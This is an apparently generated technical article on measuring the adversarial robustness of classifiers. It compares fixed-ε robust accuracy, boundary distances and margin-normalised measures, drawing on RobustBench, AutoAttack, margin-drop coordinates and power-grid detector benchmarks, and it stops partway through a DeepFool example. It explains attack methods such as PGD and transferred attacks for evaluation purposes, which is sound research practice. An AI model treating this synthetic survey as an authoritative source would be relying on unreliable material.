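# Fixed perturbation sizes and margin-normalised measures in testing the robustness of classifiers

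## Classifiers, perturbations and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Its robustness is the extent to which its answers stay correct when its inputs change. Some researchers measure this by fixing the size of the change and counting the answers that stay correct. Others measure how much each input can change before the answer becomes wrong, or scale the change to a margin of the model being tested. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders.

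### Scores and perturbations

Most classifiers compute one number per class and predict the class with the highest number. These numbers are called output scores or, in a neural network, usually logits. The input is a list of d numbers. A 32 × 32-pixel colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has d = 3,072 because each pixel has three colour values.

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, so that the classifier receives x + δ, and its size is measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖_∞, is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. A perturbation can be small in the ℓ∞ norm but large in the ℓ2 norm. For example, changing one value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in both norms. Changing all 3,072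 values by 0.01 instead gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 but an ℓ2 size of about 0.55.

The ℓ∞ norm became common for images partly because digital devices round away changes below a certain threshold. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that early work chose the norm for this reason, but argues that a human observer also responds to how many pixels change, which favours other norms. No norm can match human vision exactly, because a norm gives the same change the same size in every picture, while whether a person notices the change depends on the picture. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) make this point in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* and conclude that the choice of norm should depend on the kind of change one wants to guard against.

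A norm and a maximum size ε define a threat model, which is the set of perturbations that a test allows. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the most harmful one in that set, and finding it requires a search that uses the model. A random perturbation is drawn from a probability distribution that does not depend on the model.

In high dimensions, an adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's score far more than a random perturbation of the same size. If a score is the sum of 10,000 input values and each value can change by at most 0.01, an adversary can reduce the score by 100 by lowering every value by 0.01. If each value instead rises or falls by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains adversarial examples as the result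 of many weak, individually imperceptible changes that add up because they all push in the harmful direction.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers, with high probability, noise in a random direction changes the label only if its ℓ2 size is of the order of √d times that of the smallest label-changing perturbation, where d is the input dimension. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve little enough. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, so a model can look very stable under random noise even though a tiny, well-chosen perturbation changes its label.

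### Boundary distance and score margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The boundary between classes i and j consists of points where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, observe that these boundaries describe a classifier completely. Nothing else about the scores affects the predicted class.

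The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong. It is zero if the classifier already gets the input wrong. A tie counts as an error here, so a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary is large enough. Some authors instead use the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, so a misclassified input also has a positive distance. The two conventions agree on every input that the classifier gets right.

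The score margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes:

score margin at x = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x), where y is the correct class.

The score margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The literature calls both this quantity and the distance to the decision boundary the "margin", and both are zero at the boundary. The boundary distance is a length in the input space, in units such as pixel values, whereas the score margin is a difference between outputs, in whatever units the model's last layer produces. To tell how far an input with a score margin of 20 is from an error, one also needs to know how fast the scores change as the input moves.

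### The linear case

For a linear classifier the relation between the two margins is exact. Take two classes and a single score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The classifier predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. If f(x) stands for the gap between two class scores, then |f(x)| is the score margin of a correctly classified input. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

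A perturbation δ moves the score by w·δ, since f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ. To reach the boundary, δ must therefore satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much score a perturbation of given size can remove:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Putting |f(x)| in place of |w·δ| and dividing by ‖w‖_q shows that every perturbation that reaches the boundary has size at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Some perturbation attains this bound. In ℓ2 it runs straight along the direction of w, and in ℓ∞ it changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. So for a correctly classified input

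boundary distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the ℓ2 case as the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary, and applies this formula repeatedly to search for small perturbations of nonlinear networks.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), and suppose the positive class is correct. The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. In ℓ2 the weights have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary distance is 20/5 = 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). In ℓ∞ the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. Lowering both coordinates by 20/7 gives (1/7, 8/7), where the score is zero.

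Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score at x to 200. The ℓ2 distance is still 200/50 = 4, the ℓ∞ distance is still 200/70 = 20/7, and the classifier gives the same answer as before at every point of the plane. Judged by score margin, the second version would seem ten times as safe as the first, even though they are the same classifier. Yu (2021) notes this invariance for a general norm in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, course notes on a method that picks the linear boundary whose smallest distance to the training points is as large as possible.

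The choice of norm still matters after this scale has dropped out. Call the classifier above A, and suppose a second classifier, B, has weights (5, 0) and constant 4. At the point (3, 4), B's score is 19. Only the first coordinate affects that score, so B's boundary is 3.8 away in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A's boundary is 4 away in ℓ2 but 2.86 away in ℓ∞, so A has the more distant boundary in ℓ2 and B has it in ℓ∞. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer prove that for any single linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies all distances by one constant. That constant differs between A and B, so changing the norm can change which boundary is farther away.

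When the boundary is curved, no single constant relates a point's ℓ2 distance from the boundary to its ℓ∞ distance. The same paper gives the example of points around a parabolic boundary that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. Their ℓ∞ distances vary, so inputs that are equally robust to ℓ2 perturbations can differ in their robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations.

### More classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. For linear scores, the distance to the boundary with class k is the score gap divided by the norm of the difference in weights, (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_y − w_k‖_q, and the boundary distance is the smallest of these values. The class with the second-highest score need not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 2 points and the third-placed class by 3, and the weight differences have norms 1 and 6 respectively.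 The score margin is 2, the lead over the runner-up, whose boundary is 2 away, but the boundary with the third-placed class is only 0.5 away.

Deep networks are not linear, and no comparable formula gives their boundary distances. Close to an input, though, the gradient of the score gap between the correct class and its highest-scoring rival can take the place of w. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this gradient g in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. Under a linear approximation, a perturbation of size ε can reduce the gap by at most ε‖g‖_q. They divide score margins by this predicted drop so that multiplying all the scores by a positive number c leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio equals the boundary distance divided by ε for a linear two-class model, but only approximates it for a network, and the approximation gets worse as the boundary bends.

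Within one model, score margins carry some information about distance to the decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated both quantities on the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, using networks whose training included adversarial perturbations. In most of these networks, images with larger score margins also tended to lie farther from the boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86, but in two networks the correlations were much weaker. A strong correlation lets an engineer identify a given model's fragile inputs with a single quick computation. It does not justify comparing the score margins of two models, because multiplying all of one model's scores by ten leaves its correlation unchanged.

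### From distances to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation of size at most ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. An identity ties it to the boundary distance:

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs whose boundary distance exceeds ε.

If an input's distance exceeds ε, no allowed perturbation is large enough to cause an error. If the distance is ε or less, the smallest harmful perturbation is allowed, and the input fails the test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to define the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε.

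In a test set of five inputs with boundary distances 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the model misclassifies the input at distance 0 without any perturbation, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.75, 40% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3, where only the last input is still classified correctly. The distances determine the accuracy at every ε, but the accuracy at a single ε determines only how many distances exceed that value, not by how much. The accuracy curves of two models can therefore cross, with one model more accurate at small ε and the other at large ε.

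The identity holds for exact quantities, but for deep networks both sides are estimates because finding the true smallest perturbation is infeasible. A search finds a perturbation that causes an error, and its size is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. To check how closely the two sides agree, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of correctly classified inputs whose estimated ℓ∞ distances exceeded 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at the same ε. The mean difference across models was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. These differences are small enough for most purposes, but too large for ranking two models that are half a point apart.

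### The problem of comparison

Models with similar accuracy on clean inputs can have very different boundary distances. Paiton and colleagues measured distances around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures in networks of two sizes and found that the training method affected them far more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Suppose an input lies at distance 4 from model A's boundary and distance 2 from model B's. In a test at ε = 3, A withstands every perturbation but B does not. If the test instead limits perturbations to half of each model's own boundary distance, neither model can fail, so the test shows no difference between them.

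The choice of which perturbation size to hold fixed can decide the result of an experiment. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) studied a small, simulated quantum-computing classifier that detects tampering with power-grid measurements. A component that rescales the inputs appeared to improve robustness when every version of the classifier faced physical perturbations of the same size. The order reversed when they instead matched an upper bound on the size of the perturbations after rescaling. They advise stating which perturbation size a comparison fixes, but this leaves open which one it should fix when two models differ in margin.

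## Accuracy at a fixed perturbation size

Most published comparisons fix the perturbation size in the input space. The tester uses the same norm and the same ε for every model, whatever its margin, and reports each model's robust accuracy at that ε. This accuracy depends on the choice of ε, on which inputs the tester includes, and on how thoroughly the tester searches for harmful perturbations.

### The procedure

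The tester chooses a norm and a maximum perturbation size ε. For each test input, a search algorithm called an attack looks for a perturbation of size at most ε that makes the classifier predict a wrong class. An input survives if the classifier classifies the unperturbed input correctly and the attack fails. The measured robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that survive.

The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the input x, or at a random point within ε of it, and computes the gradient of a loss, a quantity that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the ℓ∞ norm it then repeats the step

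new x = Π(old x + α · sign(gradient of the loss)),

where α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of change in each coordinate, and Π returns any coordinate that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and ε is 8 brightness levels. The attack may set the pixel anywhere from 92 to 108. If every step raises it by 2 levels, it reaches 108 after four steps, and Π cancels the fifth. A pixel that starts at 250 can only move between 242 and 255, because 255 is the brightest value there is.

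A single step of size ε gives the worst perturbation for a linear two-class score, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so later steps can correct the direction of earlier ones. Testers therefore run many steps and often restart from several random points.

The loss matters as well. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient shrinks with 1 − p_y. In a two-class model with a score margin of 2, 1 − p_y is about 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises the margin to 200 and lowers 1 − p_y to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. The attack then stays where it started and the input survives, although the classifier's answers and boundary distances are exactly what they were before. One remedy is a loss called the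 difference of logits ratio:

(highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged.

### Customary values of ε and the RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets up a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that uses one ε for each combination of dataset and norm. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε is 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ε is 4/255 in ℓ∞. These values come from earlier papers, which chose them so that no allowed perturbation should change an input's true class.

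That criterion only sets an upper limit on ε. If a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every change of up to 8/255, the same holds at 7/255 and at 4/255. The choice of 8 is a convention, but it is useful because new results can be compared with years of older ones. The two CIFAR-10 values are also not equivalent threats. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a picture, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness levels, while the ℓ∞ limit allows all of them to change by 8 levels at once.

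The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using the difference of logits ratio. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the model's scores, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, so an input survives only if all four fail. AutoAttack has no step size for the tester to tune, which removes one common way of making a model look more robust than it is.

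Croce and colleagues' leaderboard also excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they make a prediction. Such designs can make standard attacks fail without moving the decision boundary any farther from the inputs. Excluding them makes the scores more trustworthy, but it means that readers can't use the leaderboard to judge how robust these designs are.

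AutoAttack can miss perturbations even on admitted models. Croce and colleagues noticed that, for one defence, Square Attack succeeded on many inputs where the gradient-based attacks had failed. This is suspicious because an attack with full access to a model should do better than one without. When they reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% at the same ε.

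For this reason the leaderboard ranks models by "best known robust accuracy", the lowest value that any attack has produced. In April 2026 this rule decided first place in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞. The leader was a large network from 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network that removes small variations in its internal features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that computes gradients through an approximation of the added component reduced this to 73.10%, which put MeanSparse second. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack, behind a leader at 42.66%.

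Ranking models by the AutoAttack column alone gives a different winner. In *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. His survey covers 186 models from the leaderboard, and its CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024. The leaderboard's software also seems to change slowly. At the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the latest code change as 31 March. Researchers still use the leaderboard as their common reference in 2026, but the work in its top places is about two years old.

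### The case for one shared ε

A shared ε is useful because it is set independently of the models. The noise in a camera's sensor does not depend on the classifier's margin, and neither does an intruder's ability to alter a measurement. An engineer who expects perturbations of a certain size can test each model at that ε to estimate how often such perturbations can defeat it.

A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 in ℓ∞ means that the model misclassified 26.29% of the test pictures, either before or after they were attacked. Each failure comes with a specific picture that anyone with the model can check. The result does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, at least if the attack works properly. The leaderboard also tests the submitted models under the same threat models used to train them, so it compares defences built for the same task.

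### When ε is too large or too small

Testing all models at the same ε can still fail to separate them. When ε is very small, almost every correctly classified input stays correctly classified under attack, so the ranking by robust accuracy is nearly the ranking by clean accuracy. When ε is very large, almost no inputs stay correctly classified. In both cases, the ranking depends on a few inputs.

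Huang and colleagues had this problem when they tested 42 ordinary vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for a simple classifier to use. In the ℓ∞ norm, the median encoder kept 66.7% of its correct answers under 10 steps of PGD at ε = 0.25/255, 48.7% at 0.375/255, and only 6.2% at 1/255. With 100 steps, it kept 1.3% at 1/255. The typical encoder would therefore have kept almost none at the customary 4/255. Huang and colleagues chose 0.375/255 for their ℓ∞ test, less than a tenth of the customary value, because the percentage kept at that size still varied between encoders.

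When accuracies bunch near zero, they also hide the effect of a longer attack. The median encoder lost 10.7 percentage points at 0.5/255 when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, but only 3.8 points at 1/255. The loss was smaller at the larger ε because the 10-step attack had already eliminated most of the correct answers, not because the encoders were more stable.

Choosing ε so that scores spread out is sensible for comparing models, but the value then depends on the models being compared rather than on any threat. A tester who wants both to compare models and to assess them against a threat needs several values of ε, and two models may rank differently from one value to another.

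### Which inputs count

Robust accuracy counts every input in the test set, including those that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Some researchers count only the inputs that the classifier first gets right. The two figures are related by

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × survival rate among correctly classified inputs.

Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 57%, while model B has 80% and 52%. Over all inputs, A's robust accuracy is five points higher. But A keeps 57/95 = 60% of its correct answers under perturbation and B keeps 52/80 = 65%, so B has the higher survival rate.

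The averages Bunzel reports show how large the effect of clean accuracy can be. The last column compares each model's clean accuracy with that of a network of the same or a similar design that had no adversarial training.

| Leaderboard | ε | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
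| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

In ℓ∞, mean robust accuracy is 21 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, almost entirely because CIFAR-100 is harder to classify even without perturbations. Perturbations lower accuracy by similar amounts on both, 34.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 34.1 on CIFAR-10. But the average CIFAR-100 model has fewer correct answers to begin with, so it keeps only about 48% of them, compared with about 61% for the average CIFAR-10 model. This survival rate is useful to a researcher who wants to separate the effect of perturbations from ordinary error, but a user who wants to know how often a system will be right under attack needs the accuracy over all inputs.

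The survival rate also has a weakness: it counts only the inputs a model classifies correctly, so different models are tested on different inputs. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" is right on the 10% that show cats, and no perturbation can change its answer. Its survival rate is therefore 100% at every ε, while its robust accuracy is 10%. The problem also arises, in less extreme form, whenever a weaker model gets only the easy inputs right. In the encoder study, the number of correctly classified pictures ranged from 851 to 975 out of 994. Testers can avoid the problem by using only inputs that all the compared models get right, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared adversarially trained encoders with ordinary ones.

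### Why measured values are upper bounds

If an attack finds a harmful perturbation, the input is not robust, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true one, and a better search can only lower it. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so there is no known efficient general method. Certification methods give a lower bound on the true value by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the answer, but this bound is often far too low, especially for networks trained without certification.

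A ranking by measured robust accuracy is thus a ranking of upper bounds. If model A's measured accuracy is 60% and model B's is 55%, their true accuracies could be 50% and 54%. The ranking is reliable only if there is a proof that A's true accuracy is above 55%, or good reason to think the attack worked about equally well on both models.

More computation can tighten the bounds, but AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train, according to Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They looked for a better loss instead. Cross-entropy pushes an input towards all the wrong classes at once, which can blur the direction of the search, while a loss based on the score margin pushes it towards only one. Their loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class.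 Its gradient is a weighted mixture of the gradients of two cross-entropy losses, one that pushes the input away from the correct class and one that pushes it towards the most likely wrong class. On 29 of the leaderboard's top models, with ε at the customary ℓ∞ values, they found that an attack using this loss was stronger than existing individual attacks.

### The same ε with more attack steps

Huang and colleagues measured how much attack effort alone can change a ranking. The "budget" in their paper's title refers to this effort, counted in PGD steps, not to ε. Their main test used ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25 on 994 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They kept the pretrained encoders frozen and added a new linear classifier on top of each. They attacked each image with five PGD runs at each of two step sizes, plus a one-step attack, and counted the strongest result.

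Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 200 reduced the survival rate of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, from 60.1% to 8.4%. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer originally trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. The recorded computing time on a graphics processor rose from 2.15 to 41.03 hours, which explains why many large comparisons use short attacks.

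The losses from adding attack steps were uneven enough to reverse rankings. In a check with a standard cross-entropy attack, ConvNeXt-Small kept 55.5% of its correct answers after 10 steps and ResNet-18 kept 39.8%. After 100 steps, ConvNeXt-Small kept only 28.0%, while ResNet-18 still kept 38.1%. Both tests used the same pictures, norm and ε. ViT-B/16 was still losing correct answers after 200 steps, and kept 5.9% at 500. However, the encoders that had lost most by 500 steps were almost the same ones that had lost most by 200.

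#### Margin-drop coordinates

The survival rate after a short attack gave no warning of these losses, so Huang and colleagues looked for one in the other numbers that the attack produces. For each correctly classified input they recorded four quantities:

- M, the score margin before the attack;
- L, the largest drop that the linear approximation predicts, ε‖g‖_q, with g the gradient of the margin as before;
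- D₁, the drop that a single step along the predicted worst direction really causes;
- D_k, the drop after a PGD attack with k steps.

Dividing by L gives three coordinates:

λ = M / L, κ = (L − D₁) / L, ρ = (D_k − D₁) / L.

The margin slack, λ, is the margin divided by the predicted drop. The one-step shortfall, κ, is the part of the predicted drop that the single step does not achieve. The drift, ρ, is what the longer attack gains over the single step. Only ρ depends on the number of PGD steps.

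The definitions give D₁ = (1 − κ)L and D_k = (1 − κ + ρ)L. The margin left after the attack is therefore

M − D_k = L(λ + κ − 1 − ρ),

and since L is positive, the input survives exactly when

λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0.

For a linear two-class model, the prediction is exact and extra steps gain nothing, so κ and ρ are both zero. The condition then reduces to λ > 1, which means that the distance to the boundary is greater than ε. In a network, κ and ρ measure two ways the scores depart from this case.

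Suppose an input has λ = 2 and κ = 0.5. If a 10-step attack gives ρ = 0.9, the sum is 2 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.9 = 0.6, and the input is still classified correctly. If a 200-step attack raises ρ to 1.6, the sum is −0.1, and the input is misclassified. In score units, with L = 10, the margin starts at 20. The linear approximation predicts a drop of 10, but the single step achieves only 5. The 10-step attack reduces the margin by 14, to 6, and the 200-step attack reduces it by 21, to −1.

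Huang and colleagues kept the rival class fixed as the input moved, so the margin is always the gap to the class that came second at the start. The condition therefore does not cover cases where a different class overtakes the correct one. Recomputing the margin against all classes changed their results very little.

#### What drift predicts

The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the encoders' ranking on each short-attack measure with their ranking by survival lost between 10 and 200 steps. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

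| Measure after 10 steps | Rank correlation with later loss |
|---|---|
| Survival rate | −0.006 |
| Median drift, D_k − D₁ divided by L | +0.811 |
| Same gain, not divided | +0.580 |
| Same gain, divided by the clean score margin M | +0.488 |

The survival rate was useless for this purpose. The gain from extra steps was informative. Dividing it by the predicted drop L improved the prediction, but dividing it by the model's own score margin M made the prediction worse than using the undivided gain. Both divisions remove the arbitrary scale of the scores, so removing that scale cannot explain why the results differ. Dividing by M gives ρ/λ, which mixes the gain from extra steps with the size of the margin. An encoder with a large λ can then seem stable even if a longer search keeps finding larger drops.

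A high shortfall can hide a high drift. If κ and ρ rise by the same amount, the survival condition does not change, but the survival of the input with the higher values depends on the short attack being weak. DINO ViT-S/16 and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny had nearly equal values of ρ − κ after 10 steps, but their drifts differed by 0.59 and their later losses by 37.4 points. The pattern also appeared within single encoders. Among inputs that had survived 200 steps, 500 steps broke 27.9% of those with high κ and high ρ, but none of the 478 with low values of both.

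The likely reason is curvature. Across 600 saved perturbations from six encoders, almost all of the variation in drift was associated with the gain from moving sideways, away from the initial gradient direction. A short attack mostly tests the direction that looks worst from the starting point, but some networks have a worse direction off to the side.

If a laboratory has only enough computing to run the long attack on 11 of the 42 encoders, it can use drift to choose them. The 11 encoders with the highest drift are all among the 17 that lose at least 20 points. The 11 with the highest short-attack survival include 5 of those 17, about as many as a random choice would.

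The correlation held up in other tests, at +0.882 on 11 further encoders and +0.819 in ℓ∞. Many of the encoders are closely related, which makes the estimate less precise. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of architectures, the 95% interval ran from +0.423 to +0.945. The encoders were also not adversarially trained. In four other encoders that were, going from 10 to 200 steps at the same ε broke no further inputs, mainly because their λ was much larger. The collapse of ViT-B/16 shows that a short attack is a poor way to rank undefended models, but it is not evidence that leaderboard scores for defended models are wrong by similar amounts.

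The coordinates also help explain why a repair works. The researchers made two kinds of small adjustment to a transformer called Swin-B. The first made the scores more nearly linear around each input. It reduced median drift by 1.015 but also lowered median λ by 0.601, and survival after 50 steps rose by 7.5 points. The second targeted the coordinates directly. It raised survival by 25.7 points and left λ unchanged, but reduced drift by only 0.541, so it would have looked worse than the first if judged by drift alone.

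### When models face different attacks

At a given ε, models can differ in which attacks can be run on them, as well as in attack effort. A table that mixes results from different attacks can therefore rank models by the attacks available rather than by their robustness. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) found this in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, which compared classifiers that detect cyberattacks in measurements from an electricity grid.

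They tested six kinds of classical model and two simulated quantum models on eight-number summaries of the grid data. Perturbations could change each number by at most half its standard deviation (an ℓ∞ limit). They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class and averages the two scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0.50. Under their shared protocol, they ran PGD directly on a small neural network and one of the quantum models. They tested the other models with a transferred attack, which reused perturbations computed against the neural network.

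The table gives each model's clean score, the fraction of that score that remained under the shared protocol and under a gradient attack on the model itself, and the lowest score under any of the attacks.

| Model | Clean score | Share kept, shared protocol | Share kept, own gradient attack | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-kernel support vector machine | 0.563 | 0.886 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
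| Logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.838 | 0.214 | 0.110 |
| Classical-kernel support vector machine | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.243 | 0.143 |
| Neural network | 0.465 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.282 |
| Random forest | 0.616 | 0.596 | none available | 0.195 |
| LightGBM (tree ensemble) | 0.634 | 0.589 | none available | 0.103 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.620 | 0.548 | none available | 0.088 |
| Neural network, classes weighted equally | 0.521 | 0.498 | 0.076 | 0.040 |
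| Variational quantum classifier | 0.476 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.018 |

The quantum-kernel model ranks first under the shared protocol but last in the final column. Its 0.886 came only from a transferred attack, which left it with a score of 0.499, about the same as guessing. When Islam and Shihavuddin attacked the model directly, using gradients computed through the simulated quantum circuit, it kept 0.023 of its clean score. An attack transferred from a better source, the weighted neural network, was still much weaker than the direct attack and left the quantum model with 0.74 of its clean score.

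Tree ensembles have piecewise constant outputs, so they give an attack no useful gradient to follow. Islam and Shihavuddin treat the trees' accuracy figures as upper bounds, and looser attacks that need only a model's scores pushed the accuracy of all three ensembles well below chance. The leaderboard for image classifiers avoids this problem by excluding models with zero gradients, but a power company that already uses tree ensembles cannot exclude them.

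The unweighted neural network is a poor detector, even though it has the best entry in the final column. It labels 96.6% of the data as attacks and scores worse than guessing on unperturbed data, so an attacker has few correct answers to overturn. We can therefore infer little about its boundary from the high share kept, as with the classifier that always answers "cat".

Measuring a model's score only at the largest allowed perturbation can also mislead. An attacker who may use perturbations of up to ε may also use smaller ones, so a larger limit should never leave a model with a better score. But under its own gradient attack, the classical-kernel model kept 0.685 of its score at the full limit and only 0.243 at a fifth of that limit. At the full limit, the attack made the model give almost every input the same label, which scores better than the systematically wrong labels it gave at the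 smaller size. Islam and Shihavuddin therefore report the worst result at any tested size within the limit.

One attack erred in the opposite direction, overestimating a model's robustness. HopSkipJump searches for a small harmful perturbation using only the predicted labels. With about 600 queries per input, it estimated the median distance to the quantum-kernel model's boundary at 3.41 standard deviations, the largest for any model. Yet random noise of at most 0.5 standard deviations changed 45% of that model's predictions, the most of any model tested. For many inputs, the attack had missed errors that random noise caused.

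All of these detectors were weak, and the main dataset contains many near-copies of the same measurements. Under direct attack, the classical kernel kept its advantage over the quantum one when Islam and Shihavuddin held whole files of data out of training, but on a gas-pipeline dataset and two simulated grids the advantage appeared only partly or not at all. They do not claim that quantum models are generally less robust. They recommend attacking each model directly where possible and testing it with random noise of the same size as a check.

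## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify an input, instead of fixing ε. This gives a distance for each input, and the distances from a whole test set give an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε. For deep networks the search rarely finds the exact minimum, so the distances tend to be too large.

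### The minimum-norm problem

For an input x with correct class y, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖_p, subject to f_k(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ) for some k ≠ y, and x + δ in C,

where C is the set of valid inputs, such as pictures whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, set this beside the fixed-size problem, which exchanges the goal and the constraint.

A linear classifier has one flat boundary for each pair of classes, so a formula gives the distance. Many deep networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network is linear within each region of the input space where the same units are active, but its weights differ between regions. Using the linear formula requires knowing which region contains the nearest boundary point. A hundred units allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and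 inactive units, although not all occur.

Exact solvers exist for small networks, but Ngnawé and colleagues put the solvers' practical limit at about 100,000 activations. For larger networks, testers rely on searches that may miss the nearest point.

### DeepFool and one linearised step

DeepFool treats the scores as linear around the current point. For each rival class k it divides the score gap by the length of the gap's gradient, which estimates the distance to that class's boundary, and it moves towards the class with the smallest estimate. With w = ∇f_k − ∇f_y, the update in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) is

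new x = old x + (|f_k − f_y| / ‖w‖₂²) · w.

DeepFool repeats this until the predicted class changes.

Take a model with two input values, u and v, and two classes, and let the correct class lead by

g(u, v) = 6 − 2u − v².

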